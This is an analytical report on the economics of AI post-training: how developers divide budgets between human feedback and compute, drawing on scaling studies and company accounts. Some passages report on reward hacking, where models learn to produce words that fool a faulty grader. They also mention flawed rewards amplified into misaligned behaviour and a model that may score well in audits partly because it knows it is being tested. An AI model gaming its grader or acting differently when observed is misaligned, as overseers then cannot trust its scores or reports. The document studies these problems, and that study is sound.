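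The compute used to run the grader is enough to produce this whole shift, so the shift does not mean that the model needed less learning. With rule-based rewards, 72 of every 100 units of compute went to updates and 28 to generation. Wilhelm and Kao count the compute for generation and grading in proportion to model size, so adding a 7-billion-parameter grader to a 3-billion-parameter model multiplies the 28 by 10/3, making it about 93. Updates then take 72 of 165 units, or 0.44.

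The grader used about 40% of the compute and brought little visible benefit. The best model trained with it averaged 71.4% on two maths tests, compared with 70.8% for the best model trained with a rule that checked only the final answer. The tests had 500 questions in total, so each score is uncertain by about four points either way.

The best split also depended on the measure. Accuracy on the maths tests was usually highest in the setting with the most updating. Scores from a judge of reasoning quality were highest in a middle setting, where the models trained with the process reward model scored 0.761, compared with 0.746 in the high-update setting. A developer who divided the budget by test accuracy could therefore get worse reasoning by the judge's standard.

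These differences are small, and the experiment may have been unable to identify the best split. When Wilhelm and Kao tested formulas for predicting reward, the formula with the smallest error ignored ρ and always predicted the average. They also used only one family of models and two answers per question.

### Ceiling and speed

A developer deciding whether to buy more compute also needs to know how quickly its returns fall. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor hours measuring this, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems that a program could check. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved:

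R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is compute, R₀ is the success rate near the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

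The table shows an invented case with R₀ at 20%, A at 60%, B at 1 and C_mid at 2,000 hours. It compares halving C_mid, which doubles the speed of learning, with raising the ceiling by five points.

| Compute, in hours | Original | Twice the speed | Ceiling of 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| 8,000 | 52.0% | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| 32,000 | 57.6% | 58.8% | 62.4% |
| 128,000 | 59.4% | 59.7% | 64.3% |

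Halving C_mid has the same effect as doubling compute, because only their ratio appears in the formula, so feedback that speeds up learning substitutes for compute. Feedback that raises the ceiling complements compute, because a ceiling five points higher adds 2.5 points at 2,000 hours and almost five at 128,000.

Khatri and colleagues found that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the performance ceiling of their initial method from 52% to 61%. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling, while reducing chips' idle time mainly made training faster. They did not vary feedback quality, so other studies have to show whether it would change the ceiling or the speed.

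Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied graders that make random mistakes. Their theory depends on

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A grader that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. The theory predicts that whenever J is above zero, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect grader, but more slowly. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

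In practice, training often ends before a model that learns slowly can catch up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and found that random errors mostly slowed learning, but also lowered final accuracy when the budget was fixed. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, models trained with a J of 0.3 scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the kind of error, compared with 20.8 for a model trained without grading errors.

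Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a grader wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the grader instead rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Using a trusted grader for one training step in ten turned a stall like this into a delay. Preventing collapse required the trusted grader on every other step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

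Human feedback probably follows the same pattern. Raters' random slips would mainly slow learning, while a model can learn to exploit a consistent preference for flattery. More careful rating could therefore raise the best performance that training can reach, which would make it more valuable to developers who plan longer runs. This inference rests on narrow evidence from automatic graders. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

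### The dispute over returns to reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning compute has poor returns. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised the model's score on the AIME maths competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

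Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The endpoints he quotes imply closer to 4,000 times, but a later chart for o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

The early gains took little extra compute because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the training total by about 9% if it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts equal to pretraining compute. Ord thought the leading developers were close to equal shares, so further gains would soon require much more total compute.

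Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), replied that the evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. The o1 charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better training methods can also steepen the curve, and Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same proportional increase in compute. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the cost.

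Epoch AI's objection makes the 10,000-fold figure too unreliable to plan around, but Ord's point about cost does not depend on it. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of training compute, multiplying it further is expensive whatever the slope of the scaling curve.

The two sides also disagree partly about data. Epoch AI attributes much of the likely progress since o1 to better and more varied training tasks, and data companies such as Scale AI now sell this kind of work. If people helped design those tasks, some of the apparent return on compute came from human work.

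### The missing experiment

Most of the results above are scores on problems with known answers, and the rest are mainly judgments by language models. None of these experiments varies human labels and training compute together and measures whether the model behaves honestly and safely. Wang and colleagues write that combining annotation, compute and the cost of experiments in one budget "lacks precedent in cross-scale scaling laws". The closest studies they cite weighed the dollar cost of annotation against that of compute, but did not test whether the best division of the budget is the same for larger models.

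An experiment to fill the gap could work as follows:

1. Buy 80,000 human comparisons and train separate reward models on 5,000, 20,000 and all 80,000 of them.
2. Train the same language model against each reward model three times, and save a version after 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 processor hours.
3. Test all 27 versions on tasks where the researchers know the truth but an ordinary rater could not easily find it, such as reporting whether the model's own work had failed a hidden check.

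If Q is the score for honest and safe behaviour, the researchers could then calculate

(gain in Q from extra compute with 80,000 labels) − (gain in Q from extra compute with 5,000 labels)

A positive result would mean that labels and compute are complements for alignment over this range, and a negative result would mean they are substitutes. Another set of runs could spend the same money on fewer, more carefully checked labels, and a separate set could use AI labels.

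At $3 a label and $3 a processor hour, the basic version would cost $240,000 for labels and $432,000 for training. To reliably distinguish a 2% rate of dishonest answers from a 1% rate, the tests would need about 2,300 prompts per version, or 62,000 answers in all. If experts had to check each answer at $10, testing would add about $620,000, almost as much as labels and training combined. Tasks with hidden but known answers would reduce this cost, because a program could do much of the checking.

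The researchers should also record ordinary win rates for the same 27 versions. If the versions people prefer were not the most honest ones, a developer using win rates to divide its budget would buy the wrong mix of labels and compute.

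## What company accounts show about spending on human data and compute

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but AI developers divide their budgets between human data and compute, and some of their spending is public. Two published figures seem to contradict each other. For the first, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) estimated that data-labeling companies' revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times what leading developers spent on compute to train their models.

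The accounts of Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, instead show more spending on compute than on human data. Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blog post about the prospectus Zhipu issued before selling shares in Hong Kong, puts data annotation at 6% to 7% of research and development costs and compute at about 70%. By those figures, Zhipu spent about 9 cents on annotation for every dollar of research compute, whereas Zhu and Kang's ratio implies $3.10. Most of this gap arises because the two figures count different things as compute.

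### Final runs, research compute and total compute

Zhu and Kang count only the final training runs that produced released models. Research compute also includes running experiments, training unreleased models and generating synthetic training data. Total compute adds inference, which here means running finished models for customers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference. It also estimates that only 9.6% of the research compute went to final runs. The table compares a hypothetical $500 million data bill with each total. The last column converts Zhu and Kang's ratio using OpenAI's proportions.

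| Compute counted | OpenAI's spending, 2024 | $500 million of data, as a share | Zhu and Kang's ratio, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.48 billion | 104% | 310% |
| All research compute | $5.0 billion | 10% | 30% |
| All compute, including inference | $6.8 billion | 7% | 22% |

Counting all research compute shrinks the gap with Zhipu from more than thirtyfold to about threefold. The conversion is rough because Zhu and Kang's ratio covers several developers, and the share of research compute used for final training runs varies between them. Epoch AI estimates that share at 12.3% for Zhipu and 22.6% for MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Using MiniMax's share would make the converted ratio 70%, but that share depends heavily on a guess about one video model. OpenAI's totals come from documents shown to investors before the year had ended, and Epoch AI assumed the number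 of years over which OpenAI spread its research costs.

If Zhipu's annotation cost 9% as much as its research compute, and final runs took 12.3% of that compute, annotation cost about three-quarters as much as the final runs. Epoch AI seems to have calculated the 12.3% using Zhipu's compute spending for calendar 2024, about $216 million, although it meant to use the year to June 2025, about $291 million. Using the later total lowers the share to about 9%, so annotation and final runs would have cost about the same.

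Each total suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to reproduce a known training method needs the cost of the data and of one final run. A developer dividing next year's research budget needs the total for all research compute, because testing whether new data helps takes trial runs. Total compute also includes inference, which mostly grows with the number of customers, so it is more useful for judging a company's finances than how it makes its models.

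Zhu and Kang's comparison is a poor guide to budgeting because it counts more of the spending on data than on compute. A vendor's revenue includes data for experiments, tests and models that developers never released, while the compute figure excludes the compute used for those purposes. A developer can also train several models on one dataset, but it pays for each final run separately. If the data bought in 2024 served three generations of models, its cost per generation would be about the same as the cost of compute for the final runs.

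### Testing the 3.1

Zhu and Kang added up the estimated revenue of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. This sum overstates what the developers spent with those vendors if the vendors had other customers. But it was 3.1 times the cost of the final runs, so data still cost more as long as the developers in the comparison supplied more than 32% of the vendors' revenue (1 / 3.1). The sum could also be too low, because developers use other vendors and hire some labelers directly.

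The compute figure may have a larger gap, because it leaves out GPT-4.5. Zhu and Kang counted leading models released in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, probably trained it between May and September 2024. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per hour, the training cost about $390 million. If the vendors earned $1.5 billion in total, the ratio of 3.1 implies that the counted runs cost about $480 million, and adding GPT-4.5 would lower the ratio to 1.7.

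Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure cannot describe the whole market. Zhu and Kang attribute it largely to Mercor, whose annualized revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million, but Scale AI alone earned about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor's growth could not have multiplied the total by 88. The figure may be an average of the vendors' separate growth rates, which Mercor's 100-fold growth from a very small base would inflate.

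Two case studies apply the same argument to individual models. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning, and SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600. Zhu and Kang assumed each example would cost $100 if a person made it. The table shows the data cost as a multiple of the compute cost, at that price and at two lower ones.

| Price per example | MiniMax-M1 ($500,000 of compute) | SkyRL-SQL ($360 of compute) |
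|---|---|---|
| $100 | 28 | 167 |
| $10 | 2.8 | 17 |
| $1 | 0.28 | 1.7 |

Data costs more than compute if each example costs more than $3.57 for MiniMax-M1 or 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Zhu and Kang are therefore right that their conclusion would hold even if their price per example were ten times too high. But the compute figures cover only the last stage of training, not the pretraining of the models the developers started from.

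The $100 is also what it would cost to replace the data, which may differ greatly from what the developer paid. It would buy an hour from an expert who charges $100 an hour, or 15 minutes from one who charges $400, and writing a new problem and checking its answer could easily take that long. But a problem from a public collection costs almost nothing.

Even at $100 an example, MiniMax-M1's data would have cost $14 million, about a tenth of the $142 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. That $14 million is still 28 times the cost of the compute for the one training run.

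### What the Chinese accounts leave out

Epoch AI divided the expenses of three developers into broad categories. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share offering documents, and those for Anthropic from press reports of the company's own projections.

| Expenses, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
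| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including everything else | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | counted with staff | 86 | 48 |

This breakdown has no line for data. Payments to outside data vendors would fall under "everything else", along with advertising, rent and many other costs. MiniMax therefore paid vendors at most $86 million, or 61% of what it spent on research compute, and probably far less.

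Caixin Global (2026) reports that Zhipu spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, including 1.15 billion yuan (about $160 million) on fees for computing services. Epoch AI's figure is $183 million, so the research compute in the table is approximate. The remaining 0.45 billion yuan had to cover researchers' pay and equipment as well as data, so Zhipu can have spent at most 39 cents on annotation for research per dollar of compute fees.

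This ceiling is more reliable than the 6% to 7% in the Nuefunnel post. Fees for outsourced technical services, including data annotation, made up 6.7% of Zhipu's cost of revenue in 2024 and 6.5% in the first half of 2025. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its products, and Zhipu's was only about 6% as large as its research spending. The post may have mistaken these percentages for shares of research spending. If so, the share of research spending that went to annotation is unknown and could be close to the 30 cents per dollar implied by Zhu and Kang's ratio after conversion.

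Zhipu's and MiniMax's models may need more human judgment than low spending on annotation would suggest. Nuefunnel suggests that cheap labor in China and heavy use of machine-made data could explain such low spending. Zhipu also has its own labeling operation, and the wages of any employees there would count as staff costs. A company that generates training data with a model records the expense as compute, so replacing human labels with AI feedback shifts spending from data to compute in its accounts, even though the labels do the same job.

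Some developers obtain human data indirectly by training on the outputs of other companies' models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Anthropic had already paid for the human work behind Claude's answers, so the cost of that work appears in Anthropic's accounts and not in MiniMax's. A frontier developer has fewer stronger models to copy, so it probably spends more on data relative to compute than a follower does.

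Customers also supply data for free. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists the company's developer community as a source of long records of agents at work, which the company filters and uses in training. If developers correct an agent's mistakes in these records, Z.ai gets human feedback for only the cost of storage and processing.

### Mercor's sales and Anthropic's compute bill

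Mercor, a US company that hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to train and test AI models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays The Information's account of a financial document. Those developers therefore paid Mercor about $559 million.

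Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. At an assumed average of $100 an hour, this would pay for about 4.1 million hours of work, equivalent to about 4,000 people working full time for six months. Because contractors get two-thirds of revenue, a buyer pays about $150 for each $100 a contractor earns, so a specialist who charges $400 an hour would cost the buyer about $600.

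The remaining third covers Mercor's other expenses, including compute. According to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference as on salaries. Part of what developers pay Mercor for human data therefore goes to compute providers.

Anthropic's spending is much larger. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to offer shares to the public, and a November amendment added accounts through September. Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the amended filing, reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $9.863 billion for the third quarter. That leaves $8.945 billion for the first half.

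All AI developers combined paid Mercor about 6% as much for human data as Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure.

Anthropic's compute figure includes inference, so research compute alone would be a fairer comparison with data spending. In the 2025 projections, research made up about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. If the same share applied in early 2026, research compute cost about $5.4 billion over the half-year, and Mercor's sales to all developers equal about 10% of that. Anthropic accounts for only part of those sales, but it may also buy from Scale AI, Surge AI and others. Its spending on data could be well under a tenth of its spending on research compute, or somewhat more than a tenth. Given the size of these vendors, it is very unlikely that Anthropic spends more on data than on research compute.

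Data vendors' published growth figures can exaggerate how much developers have spent. In June 2026 Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Doubling its actual revenue for the half-year gives only about $1.2 billion. Zhu and Kang's $100 million figure for Mercor was also an annual rate, so its 2024 revenue was probably lower.

Compute spending has grown just as quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were more than four times those in the same months of 2025. According to Sacra, Anthropic has also committed to pay $69.8 billion under purchase and lease agreements in the year starting October 2026. Mercor expects its annualized revenue to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, which is 4% of that commitment.

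### From a budget share to a marginal value

A developer that spends ten times as much on compute as on data does not necessarily get ten times as much from the next dollar of compute. In a well-divided budget, the last dollar buys the same improvement from either. The shares contain different information. Let MV be the marginal value of a unit of each input and p its price, with H for the quantity of human data and C for the quantity of compute. The rule for the best split then gives

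(MV_H × H) / (MV_C × C) = (p_H × H) / (p_C × C)

The left side is the gain from 1% more data divided by the gain from 1% more compute. The right side is spending on data divided by spending on compute. The best split in the earlier example was $36,000 for labels and $64,000 for compute. At that split, 1% more labels would add 0.09 points of quality and 1% more compute would add 0.16, so both sides equal about 0.56.

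If a developer spends 10 cents on human data for each dollar of research compute, and has divided its budget well, then 1% more data is worth a tenth as much as 1% more compute. Estimating marginal value from company accounts in this way assumes that the developer already knows what each input is worth. A developer that underrates human data will spend too little on it, and the estimate will then understate its value.

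Another difficulty is that accounts record average costs, while the rule depends on the cost of the next unit. Sacra reports that Anthropic's margins fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. A company short of chips may therefore pay much more for additional compute than its average cost suggests. The same can be true of specialist labor, since a vendor that has already hired the available experts in a narrow field may need to offer more to attract others.

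To decide whether to buy more of a dataset, a developer can train one copy of a model with a sample of the data and another without it, then check whether the gain justifies the price. Such tests would measure marginal value far better than any set of accounts, but the companies that run them have little reason to publish the results.

### Professional skills and alignment

The quality in that formula is whatever the developer is trying to improve, which for most purchased data now seems to be skill at professional work. Mercor hires specialists to assess models' answers in fields such as law, medicine and programming. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that AI developers want models that can do economically valuable work, and that the company has spent two years building ways to train and test models on it. Scale AI has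 moved in the same direction.

Vendors now also sell training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, with tasks for the model to attempt and usually a program that checks the results. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs them. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor's chief executive had backed Deeptune.

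Training environments make it harder to separate spending on human work from spending on compute. People design the tasks and checks once, and the model can then attempt them thousands of times. If a task costs $1,000 to build and each attempt uses 10 cents of compute, spending on compute matches the cost of building the task after 10,000 attempts. The developer may record the building cost under data, staff or software, depending on who built the task.

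Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 after spending a month expanding its training environments and reinforcement learning. The model has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2. The rate of completed tasks on Z.ai's own coding test rose by more than 50%. Z.ai describes this as close to a controlled experiment on post-training, but the training tasks and the compute increased together, so the result cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

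Z.ai's total research and development spending does not show whether the company bought better tasks or only ran its old ones for longer, because the total combines chips, researchers and data. These expenses were 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and 2.13 billion in the first half of 2026, a third more than in the same period of 2025.

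Alignment spending is even harder to find because it is spread across several categories. A researcher's pay for writing a model's principles counts as a staff cost, and the AI feedback that applies those principles counts as compute. Payments to outside experts who try to provoke dangerous answers may appear with other professional services. Only spending on human labels from a vendor would appear in that vendor's revenue, mixed with far larger purchases of coding, legal and medical work.

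Some purchased data can improve both professional skill and honesty. For example, an accountant might build a task in which the figures do not add up and reward the model for reporting the problem instead of hiding it. The task would be invoiced as professional data, although it might improve honesty more than a batch of general comparisons would.

Mercor's sales nevertheless limit how much alignment data developers can have bought from it. Even if all its sales to model developers in the first half of 2026 had been alignment data, they would have equaled only about 6% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses over the same months. If a tenth had been alignment data, the total would be about $56 million, or 0.6% of those expenses.

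## Whether alignment's share of costs will rise or fall

Mercor's sales give a rough estimate of human data spending in one half-year. Whether that spending will become a larger or smaller share of developers' budgets depends mainly on how easily compute can replace human feedback. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question.

### The cost-share formula

Suppose that quality (Q) depends on human feedback (H) and compute (C) as follows:

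Q = [αH^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)C^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which stays constant, and α is the weight on feedback, a number between 0 and 1. At the best split, the last dollar buys the same improvement from either input, so

(α/(1 − α)) × (C/H)^(1/σ) = p_H/p_C

where p_H and p_C are the prices of a unit of feedback and a unit of compute. Solving for H/C and multiplying by the price ratio gives

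spending on feedback / spending on compute = (α/(1 − α))^σ × (p_H/p_C)^(1 − σ)

When feedback becomes more expensive, the developer pays more for each label but buys fewer. If its relative price rises tenfold and σ is 0.5, the developer buys about a third as much feedback per unit of compute, and the ratio of feedback spending to compute spending rises about threefold. If σ is 2, the developer buys only a hundredth as much, and the ratio falls tenfold. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel and the ratio stays the same. When discussing cost shares, economists therefore call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

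For the developer dividing $100,000 between labels and compute, σ was 2. Halving the price of compute lowered the optimal spending on labels from $36,000 to about $22,000, as this formula predicts.

For a developer who initially spends 10 cents on feedback for each dollar of compute, the next table shows the new figure after each change.

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback becomes ten times dearer relative to compute | 32 cents | 10 cents | 1 cent |
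| Each label does the work of ten | 3 cents | 10 cents | $1.00 |
| Both of these | 10 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| α/(1 − α) halves | 7 cents | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |

A tenfold gain in label efficiency, like the one DeepMind measured against offline RLHF, cuts the cost of the same amount of useful feedback to a tenth. If feedback and compute are complements, the developer wants only a little more feedback than before, so feedback's share of spending falls. If they are substitutes, the developer shifts money from compute to feedback, and feedback's share rises.

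Better training methods and pretraining text also act as price cuts for compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of yearly training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. At a σ of 0.5, a 12-fold price cut for compute would raise the ratio of feedback spending to compute spending about 3.5-fold. The gains in text came from broader collection and better filtering, not from preference labels. The experiment covered only pretraining at a small scale.

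The last row of the table covers changes in what the developer needs from people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper on AI research from October 2026, separates these from changes in price. In the paper, a 1% improvement in technology raises the research that a unit of compute can do by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. If 20% of the judgments a developer needed required a person and μ were 0.5, doubling the level of technology would cut that share to about 14%.

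### Estimates borrowed from AI research

Nobody appears to have estimated σ for human feedback and compute. The closest estimates are for research staff and the compute they use for experiments, because economists want to know whether a chip shortage would hold back AI systems that improve themselves.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

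The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, depended on how compute was measured. It was 2.58 when compute was measured in operations, which makes staff and compute strong substitutes, but −0.10 when compute was measured in experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that staff and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. If these estimates applied to human feedback, a tenfold rise in its price relative to compute would cut the ratio of feedback spending to compute spending 38-fold at a σ of 2.58 and raise it tenfold at zero.

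The two estimates conflict because they use different units of compute. Sampling error does not explain the gap, since even with the wider of the paper's two margins of error, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays below it. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the models grew so quickly. Companies shifted money towards compute throughout. Measured in operations, that looks like buying more of an input that got cheaper, whereas measured in experiments, it looks like being unable to do without one that got more expensive.

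The same ambiguity would affect an estimate of σ for labels. Suppose the price of an operation relative to a label falls to a quarter of its old level, a training run comes to need 16 times as many operations, and spending on labels per dollar of compute halves. Then σ is 1.5 if compute is measured in operations, but 0.5 if it is measured in training runs, because a run has become four times as expensive relative to a label. Operations are the natural unit for AI feedback, since a developer can buy machine-made labels one at a time. Runs are a better unit for checking how a new dataset changes the largest model.

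Whitfill and Wu do not clearly prefer either estimate. The first uses better data, but if its model were right, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which implies a very different proportion. Their estimates would be unaffected if the true proportion were different but steady, though both could be wrong if it changed a lot over the decade.

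Later work has mostly assumed a value of σ instead of measuring it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which sets σ to 1. An older growth model, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), also starts from 1 and then considers the case where scientists are harder to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability* assumes a value below 1 between research tasks. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is a weak guide to labeling. At 0.7, a tenfold price rise would double the spending ratio.

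Research staff are not a close match for labelers either. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did none of the research before 2025. That is reasonable for those years, but it leaves out the main way compute replaces labelers, which is by producing judgments directly through AI feedback. The elasticity for routine labels is therefore probably higher than the research estimates, but it could be very low for judgments that models make badly.

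A large developer could measure the marginal value of compute and labeling directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams random compute budgets, so that differences in their results could not be due to stronger teams getting more chips. A developer could randomise labeling budgets in the same way.

### The case for a rising share

Zhu and Kang expect labeling costs to keep growing quickly because reinforcement learning needs high-quality human data, and they expect growth in compute costs to slow because chips are getting cheaper. They argue that human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if these trends continue.

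Zhu and Kang's forecast that human data's share of spending will rise requires more than higher prices for experts. It also requires human data and compute to be complements, because if developers can easily switch to compute, higher prices will shrink human data's share. Zhu and Kang's strongest argument that the two are complements is that reinforcement learning on hard problems requires answers somebody has verified.

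Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives some support for complementarity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, and going further would have required more compute and time for experiments, or data it did not have. Good post-training data takes time to design and collect. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and suggests that growth is not faster partly because training environments take time to build. If so, more chips alone would not have let OpenAI go much further.

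The same analysis shows how one component's share of costs can rise when other costs fall. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training give about the same performance as $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of newer post-training. Post-training's share of the total rises from 1% to 9%, although spending on it stays the same. Most of that spending went toward improving skill, but the share of any fixed spending on alignment data would have grown in the same way.

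Harder judgments also push in this direction. Marking the better of two chat replies might take five minutes of a $30-an-hour worker's time, or $2.50. Checking a day's worth of software written by an agent might take a specialist two hours at $150 an hour, or $300, which is 120 times as much. At a σ of 0.5, that increase alone would multiply the spending ratio by 11. σ is also plausibly low for this kind of work, because models are often worst at the judgments that take experts longest. On *TASTE*, the best model matched researchers' preferences only 60% of the time.

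Errors in feedback may also cost more than they used to. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compares ways for developers to limit the pace of AI progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, he warns that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that intense training can amplify a flaw in the reward of even one into misaligned behaviour. He connects some recently reported incidents with faulty environments. A check that has a 1% chance of preventing a $100,000 loss is worth up to $1,000. If longer training or more access to outside systems raises the loss to $1 million, the same check is worth up to $10,000. In the formula, this is a rise in α.

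The argument's claim that compute is getting cheaper is less secure than it was. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that demand from data centers has pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter of 2026 fit this pattern. Each generation of chips still does more arithmetic, so compute will probably keep getting cheaper in the long run, but a shortage can reverse the trend for a year or two.

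### The case for a falling share

AI feedback is the most direct reason to expect human labels to take a smaller share of costs. Lee and colleagues got similar results from AI labels at about a tenth of the price of human labels, and at Lambert's 2026 prices, the gap is more than a hundredfold. Where a model's judgment is good enough, the developer has little reason to pay people for theirs. If feedback and compute are complements, the savings from DeepMind's method would reduce the share further.

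Developers can also spread the cost of a dataset over several models, whereas every run needs its own compute. A commenter on Zhu and Kang's post adds that other companies can train on a model's outputs, which makes original data less valuable to whoever paid for it. Reuse works better for maths problems with checked answers, which stay correct, than for comparisons between an old model's answers, which become less informative as its successors stop writing answers like them.

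Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. Mercor's forecast for the end of 2026 implies that its revenue is doubling each year. If all human data spending doubled annually while compute spending quadrupled, 10 cents of human data spending per dollar of compute would fall to 5 cents after one year and 2.5 cents after two.

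A larger budget does not by itself change the share in the formula, because a developer with twice the money would buy twice as much of both inputs at the same prices. The share spent on labels would fall only if the need for them grew more slowly than the budget. Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis gives a reason to expect this, because if a model needs examples only to learn how to respond, a larger model needs no more of them.

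Kaplan offers newer evidence that pretraining makes alignment data more effective. He compares misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models that entered the same round of post-training.

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The best score is about 16% lower than the worst. Kaplan attributes this to more capable pretrained models generalising better from alignment training, which would mean that compute or better algorithms had increased label efficiency. He calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so part of its advantage may come from behaving well under observation. Four models are too few to separate these explanations, and audits are least informative about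 how a model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

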